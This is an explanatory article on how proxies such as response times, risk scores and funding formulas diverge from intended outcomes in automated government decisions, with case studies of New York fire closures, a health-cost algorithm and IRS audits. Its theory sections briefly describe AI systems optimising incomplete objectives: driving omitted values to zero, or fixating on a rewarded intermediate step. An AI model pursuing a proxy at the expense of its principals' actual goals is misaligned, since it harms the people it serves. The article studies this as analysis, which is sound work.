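# Proxy targets and intended outcomes in automated government decision-making

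## Proxies in government decisions and what automation changes

Governments often base decisions on a measurement that stands in for what they want. A benefits office that wants to pay each household the correct amount looks at annual income, and a city that wants fewer people to die in fires times its fire engines. In automated government decision-making, software does part of this work by calculating a payment, ranking a bid or scoring a person from recorded data, with or without an official who confirms the result. A decision can then score well on the measurement but serve its purpose badly, and the software's records may show nothing wrong.

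### Fire companies and response times in New York

An early, well-documented case began in 1968, when New York City hired the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank known for military analysis, to help its fire department. Alarms had risen from 116,000 to 227,000 in five years, with almost no growth in firefighting resources (Green and Kolesar, 2004, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*). Kolesar worked on the project, so this is an insider's history. The department's chiefs most wanted to know how many fire companies (single crews, each with its engine or ladder truck) the city needed and where to put them.

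It is hard to compare two layouts of fire companies directly by the deaths and damage under each. Moving real companies around as an experiment would be dangerous, and fatal fires are rare enough that a simulation gives only shaky estimates of them. RAND's analysts knew this. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, list the "use of internal measures of performance as proxies for global ones" among the issues they treated, along with the handling of loss of life. The team settled on response time, roughly the minutes between a company receiving the call and a truck arriving.

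The calculation had few steps. The team timed engines with stopwatches to learn how travel time grows with distance. It estimated distance with a "square root law":

$$D \approx k\sqrt{A/n}$$

Here $D$ is the average distance that a company travels to a fire, $A$ is the area of the district, $n$ is the average number of available companies in it and $k$ is a constant. Losing one company raises the average distance by about 3 percent in a district with 16 companies, and by about 15 percent in a district of the same size with four. So an analyst looking for the closure that lengthens a district's average response time least will find it where companies are close together.

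New York's fire companies stood close together where there were many fires. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), by two of the plan's fiercest critics, reports that a workload arbitration in 1968 had added 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods. *Fire Department Performance Management* (Thomson, 2012) describes the cycle that follows. In good years the city adds companies in high-fire areas, and response times there fall. In bad years the short response times mark the same areas for cuts.

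That answer depended on the officials' objective as well as the formula. Walker (1974), in *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, imagines a city with ten companies and two regions of about equal size, one with many fires and one with few. If the city wants the lowest total response time over all fires, eight companies go to the busy region. If it wants the same average response time in both regions, each gets five. Response time is the proxy in both cases, but changing the objective moves three companies. New York's cuts leaned towards equality. RAND looked for areas with response times good enough that a closure would leave them no worse off than other areas of similar hazard.

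In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project's own account from 1975, puts the savings from these changes and a new dispatch policy at over $5 million a year. A budget crisis led to further closures, and by Green and Kolesar's count the city had closed 24 company locations by 1978 and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. In 2023 The Markup, a news outlet that covers algorithms, gave a figure of 34 of the busiest stations, based on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*. Wolfe, in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal that defends the fire chief of the time, counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977. The counts differ partly because of disagreement over whether a unit that moved a few blocks and took a new number had "closed".

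Response time, measured until the truck arrives, leaves out most of the work of fighting a fire. As The Markup points out, the crew still has to find the right building, get in and bring people out, and somebody has to have checked the hydrants beforehand. Response time also doesn't reflect crew size, since four people arrive as quickly as five. In 1975 the department cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five.

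Workload is a subtler omission. In a busy district, the nearest company may already be out at another fire. RAND's large simulation could represent this, but Walker explains that the team used simpler "static" models for smaller cities because two alarms at once were rare there. Alarms overlapped less than two percent of the time in Yonkers, while Brooklyn could have 20 or 25 in progress on a summer evening. The firehouse-siting model that RAND first applied in those smaller cities was later central to New York's closings, and it also computed static response times. How much this distorted the choice of stations is unclear.

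Response time was still a defensible choice. *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), another RAND study, examined 115,000 structural fires in the city between 1968 and 1970. In nine cases out of ten, the estimated share of fires that were already serious on arrival rose with the distance travelled. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the increase was typically about 5 percent per mile. The link is real but probably weak. Only 3 to 7 percent of fires were serious at dispatch, so if the 5 percent is a relative increase, each extra mile adds a few serious fires per thousand. The study also came late; in a 1975 article that Thomson quotes, the RAND team had presumed that faster arrival would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

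Whether the closings helped burn down the South Bronx is still disputed. Wallace and Wallace (1983), in *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite*, argue that the cuts set off a spreading epidemic of fires. Wolfe responds that alarms were rising anyway, and that civilian fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, the year fires peaked. Neither side is neutral, and a citywide total can hide a rise in a few districts. The measurement had flaws regardless of which side is right about the fires.

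### Terms and instruments

The *intended outcome* of a policy is the result its makers want. Often nobody can observe it when the decision is made. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that officials use in its place. *Divergence* is the gap between how well decisions do on the proxy and how well they do on the intended outcome. In New York, the intended outcome was less death and damage, and the proxy was response time.

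*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it stands for. A measurement system can have many indicators and still have very little construct validity. Bridges and Woolcock (2022), in the World Bank working paper *Measuring What Matters*, repeat the example of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which once had 817 indicators for the delivery of public education and none for whether pupils were learning.

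A *target variable* is the recorded quantity that a predictive model estimates. In many American courts, for instance, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They care whether the defendant will commit a new crime, but the records that developers must work from show arrests. Some crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. Developers still usually have to make a new arrest the target variable.

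Proxies enter public decisions through several instruments. A *funding formula* is a fixed rule that turns data about people or places into an amount of money, such as a sum per pupil with a supplement for each pupil from a low-income household. An *award criterion* is a scored requirement that officials use to rank bids or grant applications, for example by giving a bidder's staffing plan up to 20 points out of 100. A *performance target* is a numerical level that an agency, contractor or official is held to. Under the American fire-service standard that Thomson cites, for example, an engine company should reach 90 percent of incidents within 240 seconds of travel time.

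### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Measures can also get worse because people use them. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was writing about monetary policy, where a central bank sees that two quantities move together, tries to steer one by controlling the other, and finds that they no longer move together. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people respond to the new policy.

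The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was building on Keith Hoskin's 1996 formulation. Her sentence is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers any measure that becomes a target, and more absolute, since it drops his "tend to". Her example was examination results, which distinguish less between students as good results come to be expected.

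Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" the indicator faces. Versions of the law date from 1969, so Campbell was probably the first to state the idea. The law emphasizes people who have a reason to distort the indicator, so it comes closest to describing *gaming*, which means changing behaviour or records to improve the proxy without improving the intended outcome. The Markup retells a mild example from Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, who went to help with a very slow database of veterans' disability claims. Officials soon told her that they had solved the problem. They had redefined unacceptable delay as any page that took more than two minutes to load.

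None of the three statements fits the New York case especially well. The response-time measure omitted crew size and rescue work from the first day, even without anyone gaming it. Formal models of divergence treat incomplete proxies and gamed proxies as separate problems.

### What automation changes

Proxies are unavoidable because many intended outcomes arrive long after the decision, and some are never recorded, such as a fire that stayed small because a crew was near. Paper-based administration also used proxies, often poor ones. Before RAND's model for allocating patrol cars, police departments generally favoured a "hazard" formula, a weighted average of factors such as precinct size, crime rates and arrests, with weights chosen by judgment. The operations researcher Richard Larson showed that these formulas did not work the way commanders thought.

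The fair comparison for an automated system is therefore how the office would run without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adopts the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative, which it says is usually a set of manual rules that rank people by category. In one study of housing vouchers, those categories mixed old ideas about the deserving poor with local ties and health needs, and nobody had linked them to a particular housing outcome. Crude categories can also do a great deal of good, and Bridges and Woolcock give pensions and health insurance as examples.

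What software changes first is reach. A clerk who misreads a rule gets her own files wrong, and the clerk at the next desk may get his right. A program applies one reading to every file, so its errors all point the same way. The same reading can travel between governments. RAND's patrol-car model went to more than 40 American police departments, and Liu and colleagues note that jurisdictions without the data or staff to build a system often buy one that a vendor developed for a different population. Walker's work in Yonkers shows how badly a borrowed rule can fit. The city had begun to send fewer trucks to some alarms, a policy that made sense in overloaded parts of New York. In Yonkers, whose busiest company went out about three times a day, it merely reduced fire protection. (RAND's analysis caught this, which is a point in favour of modelling.)

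Automation tends to remove local exceptions. A clerk who knows that a family earned its whole year's income in two months can set the annual figure aside. A program can do so only if someone foresaw the case and included a field for it on the form. Officials higher up may still make exceptions for people with influence. The Markup reports that when the model selected a fire station for closure in a politically powerful area, New York's decision-makers often skipped it, and areas that had already lost companies lost more.

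Code and contracts also make a proxy harder to replace. An agency may have to pay to change the database, the program and the agreement with the supplier. Even without these obstacles, agencies can keep using a proxy for a long time out of habit. In 2011 the New York fire department listed 20 more companies for closure, with average response time among its three criteria. Thomson mapped these companies and six that closed in 2003, and found that 21 of the 26 were in or right next to the areas with the most fire and medical calls.

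The program also gives its result as a number, without the assumptions behind it. When the firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods sued over the closings, the strength of the analysis helped the city win. Human oversight is the usual remedy, but it works only if officials are willing to doubt the number. An *audit trail*, the stored record of the inputs, rules, results and human actions behind a decision, can show that the program computed response times correctly, but judging whether response time was the right thing to compute requires other evidence.

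### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

Where to find the proxy depends on the kind of software. With a fixed rule, people write the formula and the program applies it. For example, a program might pay a set amount to anyone whose annual income is below a threshold. Anyone who can read the rule can find the proxy in it, and the same inputs always give the same result. RAND's siting model was close to a fixed rule, although the analysts fitted its travel times to measurements.

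To build a predictive model, developers choose a target variable and supply past cases, and a statistical procedure works out how much weight to give each piece of information. Liu and colleagues use the term for everything from a simple regression to systems that learn from images. The main proxy is the target variable, which a reader of the code could easily overlook. Developers mostly judge these models by how accurately they predict that variable, but an accurate model can still leave people no better off. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested that the system had weak or no effects on how students fared.

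A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and can then follow written instructions. An agency might give it a grant application and a scoring guide and ask for a mark. Nobody at the agency has chosen a target variable in the ordinary sense. The proxy lies partly in the scoring guide and partly in whatever features of a text the model associates with a good answer, and those features are hard to inspect. The mark can change when the instructions change slightly, and sometimes when the same request is run twice.

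Systems in use often combine several kinds of automation. For example, a language model may pull facts out of a letter, a predictive model may turn those facts into a score, and a fixed rule may refuse everyone who scores below a threshold. Each step can introduce its own proxy.

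## Theory: why optimising a proxy can move away from the goal

Optimising a proxy means choosing whatever scores highest on it. An agency does this when it funds the top-scoring tenth of applicants, and a program does it when it searches thousands of ways to place fire companies for the one with the shortest response time. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can lead away from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, but they have different causes and mostly need different remedies.

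### Selecting on a noisy score

The regressional variant needs only measurement error. Suppose a housing programme can help one applicant in ten and wants to reach those in greatest need. Need, $V$, varies across applicants as a standard normal variable, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agency can't observe it, so it ranks applicants by a score:

$$M = V + e$$

The error $e$ is also standard normal and is independent of need. The score is therefore unbiased, and its correlation with need is fairly high, at 0.71.

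The top tenth of a standard normal variable averages 1.755. The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.414. The funded group's average score is therefore 1.755 × 1.414, or 2.48. Need and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of a high score is need and half is error. The funded group's average need is 1.24, compared with 1.755 if the agency could rank applicants by need. When it ranks them by score, slightly under half of the neediest tenth get help.

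That is still far better than a lottery, which would give an average need of 0. Stricter selection raises average need further. The top 1% averages 3.77 on the score and 1.88 on need, although the gap between the two has widened. In this model, average need among those selected falls short of their average score, but selecting more strictly never lowers it.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Both are right in a way. Using Bayes' rule, the agency can correct its expectations by halving every score to get the applicant's expected need. But this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same people get the money. The correction changes who gets the money only when some scores are noisier than others, as when a village's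 average rests on 20 households and a city's on 20,000.

A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. This seems fair, since Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, while the relation between $M$ and $V$ never changes in this example. The example is still a useful baseline for comparison with cases where optimisation does harm.

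### Very large errors, and errors that depend on need

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and examine what happens as selection gets stricter. The answer depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. Errors of ten standard deviations practically never occur under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but they do occur, though rarely, under a power law, which has a heavy tail.

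Suppose an agency scores 1,000 applicants whose needs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each score equals the applicant's need, except that a data-entry fault adds 100 points to ten applications at random. If the agency funds the top 100, it funds the ten faulty applications and the 90 neediest of the rest, with an average need of about 9.1. If it funds only the top ten, it funds only the faulty applications, with an average need of about 5, the same as a lottery would give.

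El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a smoother version of this result, along with several others. Most of their results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of ever stricter selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure slowly fades | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi |
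| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | The goal rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | The goal rises, then falls back to the average without selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Power law, independent | The measure works well if the goal has the heavier tail; if the discrepancy does, the two become negatively correlated among top scorers | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
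| Exponential | Power law, with large values likelier where the goal is low | The goal falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on selection for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the agency should accept at least about half of all applicants. To select the top 1 percent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995, which social measurements are unlikely to reach. The limit is much too strict for light-tailed errors. It would rule out any selection in the housing programme, even though the programme's top tenth were much needier than average.

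The assumption most likely to fail in government is that the score's errors are independent of need. People in great need often have the least complete records. For example, someone too ill to travel to a doctor may have few recorded diagnoses. Suppose the errors in the housing programme's score have a correlation of −0.5 with need, so that the score tends to understate the need of the neediest people. The average need of the funded tenth then drops from 1.24 to 0.88, even though every distribution is still normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selection can make the goal worse without limit, but their example also requires a discrepancy whose tail is heaviest where the goal is worst.

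Other assumptions make the results too pessimistic for most agencies. The theorems describe what happens as the selected share shrinks towards zero, but a public programme might fund a tenth or a third of its applicants. The theorems also allow for extremely large errors. An error of 1,000 is impossible in a mark out of 20, but possible in a sum of money or a population count. Neither paper measures tails in real data, which Majka and El-Mhamdi list as future work. An agency can get some protection with little work by checking its very highest scores by hand.

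### Extreme cases and changed causes

In the extremal variant, optimisation leads officials to cases unlike those in which they learned to trust the proxy. For example, a welfare office might use electricity consumption as a sign of income because its data come mostly from ordinary households, among whom heavier users are better off. If the office then withdraws support from the top 1 percent of users, many of those affected could be people who run medical equipment at home or heat a badly insulated flat with electric heaters.

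Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures to two sources. The office may have fitted too simple a relationship, which looked accurate only because there were few unusual households to check it against. Or the relationship itself may be different at the extreme. A larger sample of ordinary households wouldn't have helped the welfare office much in either case. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp.

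The causal variant arises when officials change the proxy rather than whatever produces the goal. Suppose an education ministry finds that children read better in homes with many books, and posts 50 books to every family. Every home now has more books, but reading may hardly improve, because parents who like reading had been both buying the books and reading to their children. Acting on a proxy can also change a relationship that was correct at first. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a builder uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, and enough windmills then slow the wind.

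El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a similar problem with an algorithm that recommends content. Their measure correctly records what users want at the start but underestimates how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal correlate at 0.8. Yet the setting that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. They call this toy model only suggestive, but it illustrates why a test on historical data can miss harm that appears only after the algorithm starts to change people's behaviour.

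An accurate prediction can be a poor guide to action for the same reason. A job centre's model might estimate who will still be unemployed in a year if nothing changes, but the job centre has to decide who gets a place on a training course. Suppose one jobseeker has a 90 percent risk of long-term unemployment, which the course would cut to 88 percent, and another has a 50 percent risk, which it would cut to 30 percent. A perfectly accurate model would rank the first jobseeker higher, even though the course would reduce the second's risk by ten times as much.

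To choose well on this goal, the job centre needs to know how each person would fare with the course and without it, but its records will only ever show one of those outcomes. A more accurate risk score doesn't measure the difference between them, though a randomised trial can estimate the average difference for different kinds of jobseeker. Predicting risk without knowing who would benefit from help may partly explain why Wisconsin's dropout warnings seemed to do so little for students. Ranking by risk does work when the help cuts everyone's risk by about the same proportion. An agency may also decide to put the worst-off first regardless of how much the course helps them, which is a legitimate but different goal.

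### People who respond to the measure

The adversarial variant involves people with goals of their own. If an innovation fund awards points for the number of partner organisations behind each bid, applicants might collect signatures from organisations that will do no work. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. They also show that nobody has to falsify a measurement. For example, a consultancy that helps applicants could look for clients whose scores already overstate their merit.

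*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. The category does include both people who forge records and hospital managers who honestly work harder on a waiting-time target and neglect something else. An older economic model describes the honest case much more precisely.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer, the principal, who pays a worker, the agent, to do several tasks. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills in the tests. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers.)

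In a simplified version of the model, a teacher spends effort $t_1$ on tested skills and $t_2$ on untested ones, and chooses both to maximise

$$a_1 t_1 + a_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

$a_1$ and $a_2$ are the rates of pay for measured results in each task, and $C$ is the burden of the work on the teacher. The burden depends only on total effort, so an hour on tests is as tiring as an hour on essays. If the school can't measure the untested skills, $a_2$ is zero. Any positive bonus for test results makes an hour worth more to the teacher on tests than on essays, so she puts all her effort into tests. A larger bonus increases her total effort, but all of it still goes into tests.

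Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good objective measure of one task and workers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the worker's time. They also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another job with weak ones. For example, a benefits office could give simple renewals to one team and complicated cases to another, and set a speed target only for the first.

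The full model assumes a single employer who knows what the work is worth and sets pay accordingly, whereas a public agency answers to ministers, legislators and courts who may want different things. Pay in the model also rises smoothly with the measure, but government targets often set a threshold with a penalty below it, so attention goes to cases close to the threshold. A fixed wage works only if people do a decent job without a bonus. The prediction that effort moves towards measured tasks holds despite most of these differences, because it depends mainly on limited time and unequal rewards. It fails when one task helps another, as when a clerk who reads a file carefully the first time also closes it sooner.

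### Goals missing from the proxy

A proxy can also be harmful when it measures everything it covers perfectly and nobody tries to game it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource. The machine improves the attributes in its objective until it can improve them no further.

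Their worked example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. If all four start at 5, the total is 20. If the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and the other two can't go below zero, the system raises the first two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the real total falls from 20 to 14.1.

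Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is much stronger. Under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that omits even one attribute will eventually push the person's overall utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included. Early gains in revenue may justify a little less diversity, and utility rises at first in their run, but each further gain takes more from the omitted attributes until the trade-off is no longer worthwhile.

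A fire department's fixed budget fits the theorem's shared-resource condition quite well, since a planner who cared only about response time would keep cutting crew sizes to pay for more companies. The other conditions fit less well. The theorem requires an objective that never changes and a machine that optimises it indefinitely, but councils pass a new budget every year, and no department examines every possible arrangement of its crews. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh every gain, which a legal minimum crew size would prevent. Unlimited loss is therefore unlikely in an ordinary agency. A steady loss of whatever the proxy omits is much more plausible, especially if an old contract makes the proxy expensive to change.

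Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This requires somebody to know what the proxy omits. The second is for a person to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources and the world changes little between reviews. A city could use both by fixing crew sizes while it optimises locations, and then reconsidering the objective each year.

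Even a proxy that includes the real goal can fail if it also rewards a step on the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a reward for an intermediate step, worth only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, is enough to keep a machine at that step permanently. Employment services could have the same problem if a contractor earned £2,000 for placing a client in a job and £100 for each week a client spent in training. If each placement left a training place empty for 40 weeks, the contractor would average about £50 a week by placing people quickly and £100 a week by never placing anyone.

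### Why agencies and vendors choose cheap proxies

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies the principal-agent idea to the people who choose the proxy. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are the agencies and vendors that design or buy the system. They have a reason to prefer proxies that are cheap and easy to administer, because other people bear much of the cost of errors. Suppose a better measure of disability would cost an agency £2 million and save claimants £5 million in wrongly refused benefits. The public as a whole would gain £3 million, but the agency's budget would show only the £2 million expense.

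Outsiders can rarely tell how much better an agency could have done, so low effort is hard to detect. Agencies may also put too much work into preventing the errors that attract blame. Cofone and Strandburg point out that releasing a defendant who commits another crime damages the reputation of whoever made the decision, while jailing a defendant unnecessarily seldom does. The resulting system can look careful while making many avoidable mistakes that are less visible.

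Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation, which is meant to remove self-interested people from individual cases, moves their discretion to an earlier stage, when somebody picks the data, the target variable and the supplier. Vendors and agencies can then resist questions by claiming that disclosure would help people game the system or reveal trade secrets. Such claims are sometimes valid, but Cofone and Strandburg note that a table of error rates for different groups would do neither.

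Cofone and Strandburg's article is a legal analysis of incentives and doesn't estimate how often agencies behave this way. A rough proxy may be the right choice. They accept that a lottery or a simple age limit is sometimes fair and practical, because a more accurate method would cost more than the errors do. A crude test can also screen cases before a careful review.

### Fixed rules against individual judgment

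Supporters of fixed rules can make a strong numerical case even when the rule is plainly wrong. Suppose officials score need on a 100-point scale. A simple rule always gives 5 points too few. Human assessors are right on average, but their scores scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 8 points. A common way to compare the two is mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes:

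$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The rule has a bias of 5 and no variance, so its error is 25. The assessors have no bias and a variance of 64, so their error is 64. The rule is more accurate on average, and it treats people with the same facts alike. Real assessors are likely to have biases too. If they were also 5 points too low on average, their error would be 89.

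However, all of the rule's errors fall in one direction. This hardly matters if everybody loses 5 points, because the ranking stays the same and the agency can add the points back once it notices. It matters more when the bias comes from a need that the rule omits, such as the cost of a carer. A rule that is exactly right for nine people in ten and almost 16 points too low for the tenth has the same mean squared error, 25, as one that is 5 points too low for everybody. Cofone and Strandburg similarly warn that a system that is 90 percent accurate overall could be 97 percent accurate for one group and 65 percent for another.

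Assessors' errors can also average out over repeated applications. If a family applies every year and gets a different assessor each time, with independent errors, the average of its scores has a mean squared error of about 21 after three years, already lower than the rule's, and 6.4 after ten. The rule's error stays at 25 because a family with an omitted need loses the same points every year. Similarly, an appeal to a second assessor may correct an unlucky score, but an appeal that applies the same rule to the same facts can't change the result.

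Bias also does more damage when money is short. Suppose two groups have the same needs and the same spread of scores as in the housing example, but an omitted need lowers every score in the second group by 1. If the cut-off lets in 50 percent of the first group, it lets in 24 percent of the second, a ratio of about 2. If it lets in 10 percent of the first group, it lets in 2.3 percent of the second, and the ratio rises to 4.3. If it lets in 1 percent of the first group, the ratio is more than 8. The gap in percentage points shrinks as the cut-off rises, so an agency that reports only that gap will appear to be getting fairer.

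Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, reach a similar result without any bias in the scores. In their model, an agency with a fixed budget serves the highest-ranked category of people first, then the next, until the money runs out. Everyone within a category has the same chance of being served. If one group makes up more of the top categories than another, the ratio between the two groups' chances can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. They compare this with giving each category a fixed share of the budget. Once no category has more money than it can use, further cuts reduce everyone's chances in the same proportion, so the ratio stays constant. However, fixed shares mean that some money goes to people in lower-ranked categories while people in higher-ranked ones are still waiting.

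## Statistical studies of risk scores and funding formulas

To find out whether a score serves its purpose, somebody has to measure the purpose in another way. Statisticians usually do this in two steps. First they take people or places with the same score and compare them on a better measure of the intended outcome. If a score of medical need works equally well for two groups, people with equal scores should be about equally ill, whichever group they belong to:

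$$E[H \mid R, A] = E[H \mid R, B]$$

Here $R$ is the score, $H$ is the better measure of health, $A$ and $B$ are the groups, and $E$ is an average. In the second step, the researchers keep the same people and records, replace the target variable, and recompute who would be selected. If the list changes substantially, the choice of target variable matters.

### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) applied both steps to a commercial product that large American health systems use. The algorithm scores patients to find candidates for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the programme and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

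Health need isn't recorded as a single number, so the manufacturer used a proxy, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Insurance claims record this spending to the dollar. The algorithm predicted it from the previous year's claims and didn't use race.

Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have almost equal spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who checked the algorithm only against spending, its target variable, would have found very little wrong.

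Black patients were, however, in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. The gap arises because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients.

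The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used data on how ill each patient turned out to be in the year in question, which would not be available to any algorithm beforehand, so it measures the size of the problem better than it predicts what a repair would achieve.

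In a second exercise, which was closer to a repair, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. They then examined the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the selected group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
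|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The new target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 percent, still well below the 46.5 percent in the simulated swap. The selected group also accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. Whether that is a drawback depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues say such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care. If so, avoidable cost may be the most suitable of the three targets, and total cost is a worse target than avoidable cost even for saving money.

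Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, which wasn't significantly different from the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758. Some of that 84 percent reduction was probably automatic, because the new target included a measure of health and the gap was also measured in terms of health. Even so, changing the target removed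 most of the measured gap without any change to the company's data or statistical method.

### Tax audits and the kind of error they look for

Unlike the hospital algorithm, which had one purpose and a poor measure of it, a tax authority has several purposes, and the choice among them can affect who gets audited as much as any measurement error. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. Most of the analysis concerns tax year 2014. One of the researchers worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury, and the IRS gave the team unpublished details of its selection process.

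The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers for their race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. Such estimates are often wrong for individuals and can distort comparisons between groups, so the researchers calculated lower and upper bounds for the difference in audit rates. They checked the assumptions behind these bounds using a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

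One study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. These figures imply that the IRS audited between about 1.2 and 1.7 percent of Black taxpayers and about 0.4 percent of everyone else.

Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment the government makes to low-income workers through the tax system. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than most other people. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers make 21 percent of the claims and receive 43 percent of the audits. Those figures imply an audit rate about 2.8 times that of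 other claimants, close to the study's lower bound.

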